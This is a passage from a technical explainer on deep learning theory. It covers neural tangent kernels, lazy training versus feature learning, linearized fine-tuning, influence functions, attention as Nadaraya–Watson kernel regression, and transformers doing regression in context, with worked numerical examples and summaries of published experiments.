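f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

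Here k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training examples, and y − f₀(X) is the difference between the training outcomes and the untrained network's predictions. In the example, α = (2, −1). A new input with similarities of 1.8 and 1 to the two training examples gets the prediction 1.8 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 2.6, close to the outcome of the one it resembles more.

This is the minimum-norm regression of the previous section, with gradients as the inputs. Training finds the smallest weight change that fits the data. Adding a penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights changes K⁻¹ to (K + λI)⁻¹, which gives kernel ridge regression. With λ = 1, the prediction in the example falls from 2.6 to 1.65.

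### Why the kernel stays fixed in very wide networks

The derivation assumed squared error, tiny steps, long training and an invertible K, and an engineer can arrange or approximate all of these. It also assumed that the gradients do not change as the weights move, which is harder to satisfy.

In 2018 Jacot and colleagues showed that the gradients stay fixed during training in the limit of infinite width. In a network with m hidden ReLU units whose outputs are added up and divided by √m, a small change δ in each unit's weights changes the total output by about m × δ/√m, or √m × δ. Changing a prediction by 1 in a network with 10,000 units therefore requires moving each weight by only about 0.01. Such small changes switch few units on or off, so the gradients stay nearly the same.

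As width grows, the kernel also stops depending on the particular random starting weights. If only the hidden weights of this network are trained, and all inputs have length 1, the kernel of two inputs is their inner product times the share of hidden units that both inputs turn on. With infinitely many random units, that share is (180 − angle)/360, where the angle is the one between the inputs, in degrees, so the kernel can be computed from the architecture alone. It is 0.5 for identical inputs, 0.17 for inputs 60 degrees apart and 0 for inputs at right angles.

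A proof for a finite network has to deal with a circularity that Zhao describes. The errors shrink quickly if the kernel stays well-behaved, the kernel stays well-behaved if the weights stay close to their starting values, and the weights stay close if the errors shrink quickly. The proof assumes that all this holds up to some time, shows that the weights have then moved less than the assumption allowed, and so extends the time to the whole of training. If the network's output is multiplied by a scale α, the bound on the distance moved is

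√(2σₘₐₓR₀) / (ασₘᵢₙ),

where R₀ is the initial loss and the kernel's eigenvalues stay between σₘᵢₙ and σₘₐₓ before scaling. For a given initial loss, doubling the scale halves the bound.

Whether the weights barely move depends on how the network is scaled as well as how wide it is. If the outputs of the m units are divided by m instead of √m, each weight has to move by about 1 to change a prediction by 1, however wide the network is, so the hidden units change substantially during training. Simon and colleagues report that theorists now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features under this second scaling. The kernel result therefore applies to one way of scaling a very wide network, and engineers can choose another.

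### Lazy training and feature learning in a two-weight network

A model with two weights shows both kinds of training. Let

f(x) = (uv − u₀v₀)x,

where u₀ and v₀ are the starting values, so that the output starts at zero. The training set is a single example: the output must be 1 at x = 1. The gradient there is (v, u), which makes the kernel u² + v².

If u₀ = v₀ = 10, the two weights stay equal during training and must reach uv = 101, so each ends at about 10.05. The kernel rises 1%, from 200 to 202. The linear approximation also gives 10.05 for both weights, and at those values the true output is 1.0025. Researchers call this lazy training.

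If the weights instead start at u₀ = v₀ = 0.1, the product must reach 1.01, so each weight ends at about 1.005 and the kernel grows from 0.02 to 2.02. The linear approximation fails here because it would move each weight to 5.1, where the true output is 26. It also underestimates the speed of learning. With the kernel fixed at 0.02, the output would reach one half at t = 35, but the kernel grows during training, so the output reaches one half at t = 2.3.

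With one input and one example, both starts end at the same function, f(x) = x, but with two inputs they can end at different functions. Suppose each input has its own pair of weights and the training point is the one from the previous section, x = (1, 2) with outcome 5. Starting weights of 10 lead to fitted coefficients of about (1.00, 2.00), which is the minimum-norm solution, while starting weights of 0.1 lead to about (0.15, 2.43). In the second case, the second input's weights grow faster because that input has the larger effect on the output, and their growth speeds up further learning from it. The kernel starts by treating the inputs equally and ends by giving the second about 16 times the weight of the first, which is a small example of feature learning. For a new input of (2, 1), the lazy model, which started from weights of 10, predicts 4.0 and the other predicts 2.7.

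The second result is close to one from the lasso, a regression method that penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients and tends to set many of them to zero. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, the network's coefficients approach (0, 2.5), the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. The lasso approaches the same solution as its penalty shrinks. Training outside the lazy regime can therefore still match a known estimator, but a match like this is available only for very simple networks.

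Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach, who named lazy training, showed the same contrast in an ordinary network in 2019, and Simon and colleagues reproduce the experiment. A network with 200 hidden ReLU units learns to match one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the larger network's hidden weights grow and gather around the directions of the three units. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also falls, but the weights hardly move.

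### Tests of the equivalence

In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the kernel formula predicts the errors of real, very wide networks. They trained ReLU networks with 10,000 units per hidden layer on simulated data with 15 inputs, using small steps and thousands of passes through the data. They compared these networks with kernel regressions that used three published or derived versions of the NTK. The errors below are root mean squared errors on new data, averaged over 50 trials.

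| Model | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| NTK, version of Liu and colleagues | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| NTK, version of Jacot and colleagues | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| NTK, version without bias terms | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Kernel of an untrained network | 0.063 | 0.064 |

A second layer reduced the network's error by 7%, but it left two of the NTK errors almost unchanged and raised the third by 3%. The kernel in the last row describes untrained networks with random weights, yet it predicted about as well as the NTKs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence does not hold well in practice.

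The gap between the networks and the kernels is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers simulated the outcomes from their own one-layer NTK, so that kernel was bound to do well. The formula also describes the result of infinitely long training, while the networks stopped after 3,000 or 6,000 passes. Errors in directions with small eigenvalues can take far longer to disappear. The different responses to a second layer are better evidence, because they concern the direction of the change. They show that the theorem was not a good guide even with 10,000 units and a small learning rate, though they do not contradict it, because it describes a limit.

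*Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (Minoza, Medina and Ibañez, 2026) argues that attention would need an impractically large width to enter the kernel regime. The model it studies processes images, and attends over training examples rather than over the tokens in a text. It replaces each image with a sum of all the training images, each weighted by its inner product with that image, and passes the result to a two-layer ReLU network. The attention step has no trained weights and no softmax.

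The step replaces G, the table of inner products between images, with G³. If the largest positive eigenvalue of G is κ times the smallest, the ratio for G³ is κ³. Slow directions become much slower relative to fast ones, and the finite network's kernel has to be accurate enough to get even the slowest right. The resulting width is on the order of κ⁶ n log n for n training examples. For MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, κ is about 1,200. The width exceeds 10²⁴ for MNIST and 10²⁹ for the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 12,288 for GPT-3.

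The proof by Minoza and colleagues puts an upper limit on the kernel's error. It shows that a width of 10²⁴ is enough but leaves open whether a much smaller one would do, although they present this as a width the network must have. Their measurements give the claim some independent support. Between widths of 16 and 4,096, the distance between the trained network and its kernel prediction on CIFAR-10 fell from 246 to 57 for an ordinary ReLU network and rose from 3.7 to 12.6 for the attention model. Even so, the attention model was closer to its kernel prediction at every width they list for that data set. When they tried softmax attention in the same set-up, the attention weights were so nearly uniform that every image turned into roughly the average training image. This makes the set-up a poor guide to transformers, whose attention uses trained weights to pick out relevant tokens.

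A different result does cover attention over tokens. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, prove that a sufficiently wide transformer stays close to its linear approximation, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. They divide the attention scores by the size of the attention head, where standard transformers divide by its square root, and they use very small learning rates. So transformers can have a kernel limit, but the proof does not establish that the models in use are near it. (The "kernel" here compares gradients, unlike the one in descriptions of attention as a kernel smoother, which compares tokens.)

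### What a fixed kernel leaves out

Simon and colleagues count kernel regression among the solvable special cases of deep learning, along with deep linear networks, such as the two-weight model above, and some models with simple artificial targets. They compare these cases to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom. Physicists study those systems because they can solve them exactly, and learn from them what to look for in other systems.

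The kernel K depends on the network's architecture, and a linearized network most easily learns functions in the directions where K has large eigenvalues. Theorists can predict the network's average error on new data from K and the structure of the inputs. These predictions include double descent and the steady improvement of models with more data.

The kernel comparison fails mainly in predicting how much data a network needs. Suppose the outcome depends on one direction in a space of 1,000 inputs. A kernel fixed in advance can't single out that direction, so its fit must allow for all of them. A network that learns features can enlarge the weights along the relevant direction, as the two-input model did with its second input. For several targets of this kind, theorists have proved that networks need fewer examples than any such kernel method. Linearized models therefore tend to make learning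 look harder than it is. They also avoid the difficulty of training on a loss with many low points, because their own loss is bowl-shaped.

### Fine-tuning language models

The kernel account is more likely to hold when training starts from a model that is already good. Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller data set for a particular task, and often needs only small changes to the weights. Here θ₀ is the pretrained model, so the features in the linear regression are the gradients of a network that has already learned about language, and the feature learning the task requires may already have happened.

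Sadhika Malladi and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 on 14 language tasks. They found that fine-tuning often behaved like kernel regression if the task was phrased as filling in a blank. For example, to classify a film review, the model is given the review followed by "It was" and predicts either "great" or "terrible". Because this resembles pretraining, the model starts near a solution. Their theory relied on this by assuming that the gradient for the new task becomes negligible at the pretrained weights as the width grows. On some of the tasks, the linear approximation did not describe fine-tuning even with a suitable prompt. Sun and Raskutti's later proof does not need the assumption about the gradient, but it requires the network to be very wide.

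Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, make fine-tuning more linear by adding (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, which penalizes distance from the pretrained weights. Under assumptions about the network's smoothness, the bound on how far the weights can move then levels off as training continues, whereas without the penalty it keeps growing.

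The main experiments fine-tune RoBERTa base, a model with 125 million parameters, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive. In the table, "moved" is the distance from the starting weights, and "gap" is the distance between the fine-tuned model's outputs and its linear approximation's.

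| λ | CoLA moved | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 moved | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 barely lowered accuracy. It reduced the distance the weights moved by 64% on CoLA and 87% on SST-2, but reduced the gap between the model and its linear approximation by only 24% and 18%. On SST-2, a mild penalty widened the gap, and the most accurate model in the table was furthest from its linear approximation. The penalty therefore makes fine-tuning more linear, but the approximation is still not exact.

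Rahimi Afzal and colleagues stress that their linearity analysis covers only fine-tuning with this penalty. They suspect that ordinary fine-tuning often has a similar bias towards the pretrained weights, but do not prove it. Their paper's title implies a broader result. The models are also small by current standards, and sorting sentences into two classes is a much less demanding task than the post-training of a chatbot.

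Where the linear approximation is good, the kernel can be used to predict how well fine-tuning will work. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel K from 32 training examples and took the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, after adding a small constant to both. With one choice of trainable weights, the ratio was 2,320 for CoLA, 451 for SST-2, 39 for Yelp reviews and 10 for IMDb reviews. Accuracy rose as the ratio fell, from 73% on CoLA to 89% on IMDb. For Yelp, computing the kernel took 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours. But with only four data sets, this pattern could easily be due to chance, and within a task the ratio was a poor guide to which layers to train. On CoLA, the setting with the lowest ratio had slightly lower accuracy than one with a ratio three times as high.

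The kernel view also suggests why fine-tuning usually needs only two to five passes through the data, which is the question that motivated Sun and Raskutti. Training fits the directions with large kernel eigenvalues first. If those directions contain most of what the task requires, later passes mainly fit noise, and stopping early has an effect similar to a ridge penalty.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

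An analyst can also work out how much each data point contributed to a regression's prediction. The straight rent line predicts about 4,357 yuan for a flat of 50 square metres. One of the six flats is unusually cheap, at 3,800 yuan for 52 square metres. Without it, the prediction would be 4,579 yuan, so that flat lowers the estimate by 222 yuan. For linear regression, a formula gives this number without fitting the line again. Kernel regression has a similar formula, based on the inverse of K + λI.

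Influence functions apply the idea to neural networks by estimating how a prediction, or its error, would change if a training example were missing. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017, borrowing from statistical work on outliers. Auditors can use them to look for mislabelled or deliberately poisoned data, and to investigate which documents led a language model to an answer. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, for which retraining without each document in turn would be infeasible.

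Minoza and colleagues point out that the leading methods for scoring training examples as helpful or harmful rely on a kernel approximation, so the scores lose their theoretical justification if a network is far from the lazy regime. They tested the scores' stability by making adversarial changes to influential training images, too small to matter to a human viewer, and counting how many of the most helpful 10% of examples were then scored as harmful. With ten classes, 3% switched in an ordinary ReLU network on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while 29% switched on MNIST and 19% on CIFAR-10 in the attention model. With only two CIFAR-10 classes, cars and planes, the difference between the models disappeared, at 16% and 14%.

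These figures measure how easily someone could manipulate the scores, which matters if an auditor is looking for poisoned data. They do not measure accuracy, since a changed image may really have a different influence, and the researchers computed the scores from a kernel formula both times. Checking accuracy requires comparing the scores with the effect of removing an example and retraining. For linear models, influence estimates agree well with that effect, but for neural networks the agreement is often poor. Juhan Bae and colleagues examined this comparison in 2022 and found that the estimates come closer to the effect of adjusting the trained network to discount one example while keeping its weights and its other predictions near their current values. The estimates are therefore useful for finding examples that a model currently depends on, but they are weaker evidence about what it would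 have learned without those examples.

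## A single attention layer as a weighted average of examples

The neural tangent kernel compares training examples with one another. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, compares the tokens of a single text each time the model runs. The formula for attention closely matches that of a regression estimator that Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson published independently in 1964.

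### Queries, keys and values

An ordinary lookup table returns a value only if the request, or query, matches a stored key exactly. The textbook chapter *Queries, Keys, and Values*, from Dive into Deep Learning, introduces attention as an approximate lookup. Suppose a table stores the value 10 under key 2 and the value 20 under key 5, and the query is 4. Neither key matches, so each gets a score. In the chapter, each key's score is minus its squared distance from the query, which gives −4 and −1 here. The softmax function turns these scores into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the answer is the weighted average of the two values, 19.5.

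A transformer computes its own queries, keys and values. It multiplies each token's list of numbers, x, by three trained matrices to get a query q = Ax, a key k = Bx and a value v = Cx. Queries and keys have the same number of entries, d, which is often 64 or 128. The output for a token with query q is

Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d).

In a language model, the sums for each token run over that token and all earlier ones. Dividing the scores by √d keeps them from growing with the number of entries in the query and key vectors.

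Separate queries and keys allow the attention score between two tokens to differ by direction. *Supervised learning pays attention* (Craig and Tibshirani, 2025) gives the example "Harvey played with Jonny on the swings before he went home". To work out who "he" is, the model should put a large weight on "Harvey" when it processes "he". But when it processes "Harvey", the model may need to put more weight on "played" than on "he". If each token used one vector as both query and key, the score between "he" and "Harvey" would have to be the same in both directions.

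Suppose the query is (1, 0), the keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the values are 10, 4 and 0. Without the division by √d, the scores are 1, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 4.086, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The output is 7.63. Although the query is identical to the first key, about a third of the weight goes to the other two.

### The Nadaraya–Watson estimator

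Nadaraya and Watson wanted to estimate the regression function without assuming a formula such as a straight line. Their estimator averages the observed outcomes, with more weight on examples whose inputs resemble the new input x:

f(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)yᵢ / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ).

A common choice for K is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²). The bandwidth h determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

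To compare this with attention, put the query in place of x, the keys in place of the xᵢ and the values in place of the yᵢ. The squared distance between a query and a key is ‖q‖² + ‖kᵢ‖² − 2q·kᵢ, so the Gaussian kernel equals

exp(−‖q‖²/2h²) × exp(−‖kᵢ‖²/2h²) × exp(q·kᵢ/h²).

The first factor is the same for every key, so it cancels in the division. If all the keys have the same length, the second factor cancels too. Only the third is left, and with h² = √d it gives exactly the attention weights.

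In the worked example, the squared distances from the query are 0, 2 and 4. With h = 1, the Gaussian kernel gives 1, 0.368 and 0.135. Dividing each by their sum gives the same weights as before, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the same output, 7.63. Restoring the division by √2 widens the bandwidth to 1.19 and lowers the output to 6.90.

Standard attention does not force keys to have equal lengths, so a key far from the query can get more weight than a near one. For the query (1, 0), a key at (3, 0) has a score of 3, while a key at (1, 0), the same point as the query, has a score of 1. Attention therefore gives the distant key 7.4 times the weight of the near one, while the Gaussian kernel would give it 0.14 times the weight. Some large models use query-key normalization, which rescales queries and keys to a common length, to stabilize training. *Local Linear Attention* (Zuo, Yin and colleagues,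 2025) argues that the comparison does not strictly need equal lengths, because the leftover factor exp(‖kᵢ‖²/2h²) can count as an extra weight on each example.

The kernel regression in the previous section inverted the table of similarities between training examples, so its predictions matched every training outcome. Nadaraya–Watson uses only the similarities between the new input and each example. In the worked example, kernel regression with the inverse would return 10 for a query at the first key, while attention returns 7.63. *Cubit* (2026) makes the same distinction and proposes a transformer layer based on kernel ridge regression, which solves for all the examples together.

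### Attention as regression on the text so far

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, derive softmax attention and many of its competitors from a single procedure. A layer first memorizes the key-value pairs by finding a function m that makes

½ Σᵢ γᵢ‖vᵢ − m(kᵢ)‖²

small. It then applies m to the query. The designer chooses the weights γᵢ, the class of functions that m may come from, and the method of minimization.

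For softmax attention, the weights γᵢ are the similarities between the query and the keys, and the fitted function m is a constant c. Setting the derivative of the weighted squared error to zero gives Σᵢ γᵢ(vᵢ − c) = 0, so c is the weighted average of the values vᵢ. The layer solves a new regression for every query, which requires keeping all the earlier keys and values, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length.

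Linear attention is a cheaper alternative. Here m is a matrix M, the weights are equal, and the exact least-squares solution is

M = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

Linear attention leaves out the inverse and uses M = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ, which a program can update by adding one term per token. In the worked example, the exact solution is M = (5, 4), which outputs 5 for the query, while linear attention has M = (10, 4) and outputs 10. Linear attention gives the same result as one step of gradient descent from zero with a learning rate of 1. This result is exact only if the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and here two of them lie along the same line.

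DeltaNet takes one gradient step for each new pair, starting from the previous M:

M ← M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ.

The step corrects the difference between the new value and the value that M already returns for that key. Signal engineers have long used the same update, called the Widrow–Hoff algorithm. In the example, with β = 1, M goes from (10, 0) to (10, 4) and then to (0, 4). The third key points the opposite way to the first, so storing a 0 under it erases the 10, and the output is 0. If the same pairs arrive in reverse order, the output is 10.

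| Layer | Weights | Function | Solver | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | similarity to query | constant | exact | 7.63 |
| Least-squares layer | equal | linear | exact | 5 |
| Linear attention | equal | linear | one gradient step | 10 |
| Linear attention with forgetting (factor 0.5) | halved with each new token | linear | one gradient step | 2.5 |
| DeltaNet (β = 1) | equal | linear | one gradient step per pair | 0 |

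All five layers start from the same three pairs and reduce a squared error, but their outputs range from 0 to 10. Knowing that a layer performs a regression is therefore not enough to predict its output.

Wang and colleagues tested several of these layers on a regression problem without training any weights. They generated 256 keys of 64 numbers each, making each key a slightly shrunken copy of the previous one plus noise. The value for each key was the next key, rescaled to length 1, so the task resembled next-token prediction. A quarter of the way through the sequence, the keys began to change more slowly. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys were unlike the new ones, so they got little weight. The least-squares layer weighted old and new pairs equally and kept making large errors. Linear attention did worst because the entries of the keys were correlated.

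The second experiment tested memory. If a text contains "Hakuna Matata" and later "Hakuna", a model can complete the phrase by looking up what followed the word last time. Wang and colleagues built each key from the previous token and each value from the current one, so that a layer stored pairs such as (Hakuna, Matata). With 64 pairs and vectors of 64 numbers, linear attention recalled every pair, however long the sequence was. With 128 pairs, the least-squares layer still succeeded, but linear attention made mistakes, because at most 64 vectors of that size can be at right angles to one another.

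These experiments show that the layers carry out regression when given a regression problem. The researchers supplied the keys and values in the first experiment and chose which tokens to pair in the second, but a trained transformer has to construct its own pairs.

### Other kernels and local lines

If attention is a kernel method, designers can borrow from sixty years of work on kernels. The Gaussian kernel never gives any example a weight of exactly zero, which is a known weakness. Suppose one relevant token in an attention layer scores 5 points higher than all the others. In a text of 100 tokens it gets 60% of the weight, but in a text of 10,000 tokens it gets only 1.5%.

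A compact kernel gives zero weight to everything beyond a certain distance. One example is the Epanechnikov kernel, which is proportional to 1 − ‖x − xᵢ‖²/h² within the bandwidth and zero outside it. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* that sparsemax, an existing alternative to softmax, is Nadaraya–Watson regression with this kernel and a bandwidth that adjusts to each query. In the worked example, the bandwidth is √2, exactly the distance to the second key, so the first key gets all the weight and the output is 10.

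They tested such kernels in Memory Mosaics, an architecture similar to a transformer in which each token uses the same vector as query and key. In one test, the models had to infer the rules of an artificial language from 10 to 20 example strings. After training on 1,000 examples, an ordinary transformer predicted the last token correctly 54.5% of the time, Memory Mosaics with a Gaussian kernel 93.9%, and Memory Mosaics with sparsemax 94.2%, so the architecture mattered much more than the kernel. After 40,000 examples, all three scored about 95.5%.

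Compact kernels helped more with long inputs. In a recall task, models trained on sequences of 64 tokens were tested on sequences 32 times as long. Models using a compact kernel called the triweight gave exactly correct answers 61% of the time, compared with 27% for those using a Gaussian kernel restricted to the 32 nearest keys. On a set of simple children's stories, models with one or eight layers predicted text better with compact kernels of adjustable bandwidth than with softmax, but at 12 layers the difference nearly disappeared. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether large language models would benefit.

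Nadaraya–Watson also cannot follow a trend beyond the data, because its prediction is a weighted average of the examples. The most expensive of the six flats in the rent example costs 6,600 yuan, so no weighted average of the six can exceed that. The straight line predicts about 7,660 yuan for a flat of 90 square metres. Similar errors occur just inside the edge of the data, because most of the neighbours there are on one side.

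Statisticians deal with this by fitting a weighted line around each new input instead of a weighted constant. Zuo and colleagues turned that method into a layer called local linear attention. Without a ridge penalty, it returns 10 in the worked example, because a plane can pass through all three points. They tested it on sequences of 1,024 pairs in which the relation between keys and values was linear but changed from segment to segment. An exact linear regression did better in the first segment, but local linear attention had the lowest error after that. It also kept improving within each segment, while softmax attention did not. In small trained models, local linear attention was best at recalling stored pairs but only equalled softmax at tracking items through a series of swaps. It takes considerably more computation than softmax, and Zuo and colleagues have not tried it in a large language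 model.

Their theory also makes the success of ordinary attention look surprising. For functions that are steep near the edge of the data, the squared error of Nadaraya–Watson falls in proportion to n^(−3/(d+3)), where n is the number of pairs and d the number of entries in a key. The error of the local linear method falls at least as fast as n^(−4/(d+4)). With d = 64, halving the error would take about 5.3 million times as many pairs with the first method and 131,000 times as many with the second. No text is long enough to supply that many pairs, so a head with 64-number keys can work well only if training has placed the relevant tokens close to the query before the head averages them.

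### Values that nobody observed

In a regression, the outcomes are observations, such as the rents of real flats, whereas in attention the network computes the values from the same tokens as the keys. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) starts with data pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and states that an attention head is algebraically identical to the Nadaraya–Watson estimator of E[Y|X]. But it defines each value as a matrix times xᵢ, so the head averages a function of the inputs, and the outcomes yᵢ never enter the calculation.

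Keys are much shorter than the lists of numbers they come from, so tokens with similar keys can have different values, and the average summarizes something about the text. If the key matrix B had an inverse, every value would be an exact linear function of its key, v = CB⁻¹k, with the same coefficients in every text, and there would be no unknown relation to estimate. In either case, training determines what the keys and values contain. Sometimes it produces pairs like (Hakuna, Matata), in which the value is something that followed the key. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that complete repeated phrases in this way and named them induction heads.

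Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, tested the regression interpretation on layers designed around it. Each of these test-time training layers contains a small network, which gradient descent trains to predict values from keys as the model processes its input. The layer then applies this network to the query. DeltaNet is the special case where the inner network is a single linear layer.

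If the inner regression explained why these layers work, a better fit should help. More gradient steps usually did improve the fit, but they made the model's predictions worse. The researchers then retrained models with the inner update reversed, so that it increased the regression error. The results hardly changed:

| Version | Language model perplexity (lower is better) | Image classification accuracy |
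|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 79.34% |
| Inner update reversed | 16.19 | 79.61% |
| Keys used in place of queries | 16.18 | 79.18% |

(Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy.)

In linear attention, one reversed gradient step from zero gives −Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ, so the output in the worked example becomes −10 instead of 10. Training can undo this by reversing the sign of the value matrix C, and the layer then computes the same function as before. This correction would be impossible if the targets were observed outcomes, such as rents, because their values are fixed. When the network produces its own targets, a low regression error is not evidence that the layer's output is useful.

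This experiment does not cover softmax attention. Liu, Elflein and colleagues expect that replacing queries with keys there would do serious damage, because each token would mostly retrieve itself. Their result suggests that the regression a layer's designers had in mind may not describe what the layer does.

### Trained similarity

Classical kernel regression measures similarity by the distance between inputs, and the analyst chooses at most the kernel and the bandwidth. Attention instead scores the similarity of two tokens x and x′ as xᵀAᵀBx′, and training adjusts the matrices A and B to improve the model's final predictions. Two words with very different meanings can therefore get a high score if one helps predict what follows the other.

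Craig and Tibshirani consider this the main difference between the two methods, and they applied the idea to ordinary data tables. For each new case, they fit a separate lasso regression that gives more weight to similar training cases. Two cases are similar if a random forest trained to predict the outcome tends to group them together. They then blend the result with a lasso fitted to all the data. The blend predicted better than the plain lasso on 11 of 12 public data sets. Its weights are easy to inspect because each one belongs to a named training case. They note that the many heads and layers in a transformer make its similarity matrices hard to interpret.

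The matrices are also not unique. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, points out that rotating all queries and keys by the same amount leaves every score unchanged, so the data determine only the product AᵀB. Even the product is not fixed, because the lists of numbers that represent the tokens are also trained, and changing them can cancel a change in the product. Like a hidden weight in a small network, a single matrix entry therefore has no meaningful standard error.

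### Word order, heads and layers

A weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms. Without information about position, a single attention layer would produce the same output for the last word of a sentence however the earlier words were arranged. Transformers therefore encode each token's position, for example by adding a position vector to the token's vector. Two copies of the same word then have different keys, and similarity depends partly on where the tokens are.

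A layer also contains many heads, each with its own matrices. Shalizi describes them as several kernel smoothers running side by side, and another matrix combines their outputs linearly. He is unsure why having several helps. They might act as an ensemble that averages out errors, or one of the kernels might turn out to be useful.

The regression interpretation weakens most when layers are stacked, because the stack is not a smoother of the original data. If every layer only averaged, with fixed weights, the stack would compute a weighted average of the original values, and doubling those values would double the output. But each layer computes its weights from the previous layer's output, so doubling that output can change the weights too. Suppose two tokens have the outputs 1 and 0, and the next layer uses these numbers as its queries, keys and values. For the first token, the scores are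 1 and 0, and the new output is 0.73. If the outputs double to 2 and 0, the scores become 4 and 0, and the new output is 1.96 instead of 1.46.

Between attention steps, each token also passes through a feed-forward network, which can move it outside the range that averaging could reach. By the middle of a large model, the "examples" that a head averages are the results of dozens of earlier computations. The algebra of a single head does not show whether several layers together can carry out a regression on data in a prompt.

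### Is attention kernel regression?

Fokoué compares the two formulas and concludes that "attention is data-driven kernel regression over sequences". This follows from the algebra for a single head with fixed matrices and keys of equal length. The observation led to local linear attention, and it explains how a head's bandwidth and the lengths of its keys affect its output. Shalizi, who reached the same view independently, credits Tsai and colleagues with publishing it first, in 2019.

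The claim is too strong if it means that a head estimates a regression function as Nadaraya and Watson intended. Their estimator approaches E[Y|X] as data accumulate if the examples are suitably sampled observations of X and Y and the bandwidth shrinks at the right rate. Tokens in a text depend heavily on one another, a standard head uses the same √d for texts of any length, and there is no observed Y. A head therefore computes the same kind of weighted average, but without the estimator's guarantees. Fokoué's other description, a "learnable, parameterized version of kernel smoothing", is more accurate because it includes the training.

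Shalizi adds that many able researchers worked on kernel methods for years without getting results close to those of modern language models. They already had the weighted average, and transformers added trained queries, keys and values, along with many layers in which to refine them.

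## Transformers trained to do regression from examples in the prompt

In a language model, an attention head averages values computed by the network rather than observed outcomes. In 2022 several groups studied a simpler case by training small transformers from scratch on prompts that were data sets, with known inputs and outcomes. They then compared the trained models with standard estimators. Early results suggested that transformers learn to perform gradient descent and least squares, but later tests on data unlike the training data have made this claim hard to defend for standard transformers.

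### Learning linear functions from a prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) designed the experiment that most of this research follows, in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* For each prompt, they drew a new linear function of 20 inputs, f(x) = w·x, with random weights w. The prompt listed x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, and the transformer predicted each f(xᵢ) from xᵢ and the pairs before it. The model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and was trained with squared-error loss on 32 million functions, each appearing in a single prompt. Its weights stayed fixed after training.

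The set-up contains two regressions. The data points of the inner one are the pairs in a prompt, while the outer one takes whole prompts as inputs and fits the transformer's weights. The outer regression uses squared error, so training pushes the model towards the average outcome given everything in the prompt. If the linear function's weights w are Gaussian and the outcomes contain no noise, that average is the minimum-norm least-squares prediction. A transformer that succeeds at the outer regression must therefore agree with least squares on prompts like those in training, whatever it computes internally. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, note that least squares also counts as an in-context learner because it turns a list of examples into a prediction, but the transformer's procedure comes from training.

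The transformer's predictions closely matched those of least squares. Garg and colleagues scaled the squared error so that always predicting zero scores 1. With 20 examples, which determine the 20 weights exactly, the transformer scored 0.02, and with 40 examples it scored 0.0006. Least squares scores 0 both times. Memorizing the training functions cannot explain these scores, because even the closest of the 32 million weight vectors used in training would have scored about 0.2.

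The same training method also worked for other kinds of function. When only three of the 20 weights were nonzero, a transformer trained on such functions nearly matched the lasso. On small random decision trees, with 100 examples, a transformer's error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard program that fits many trees in sequence. The transformer had an advantage because it had trained on millions of trees from the same distribution, while XGBoost had only the 100 examples.

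### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

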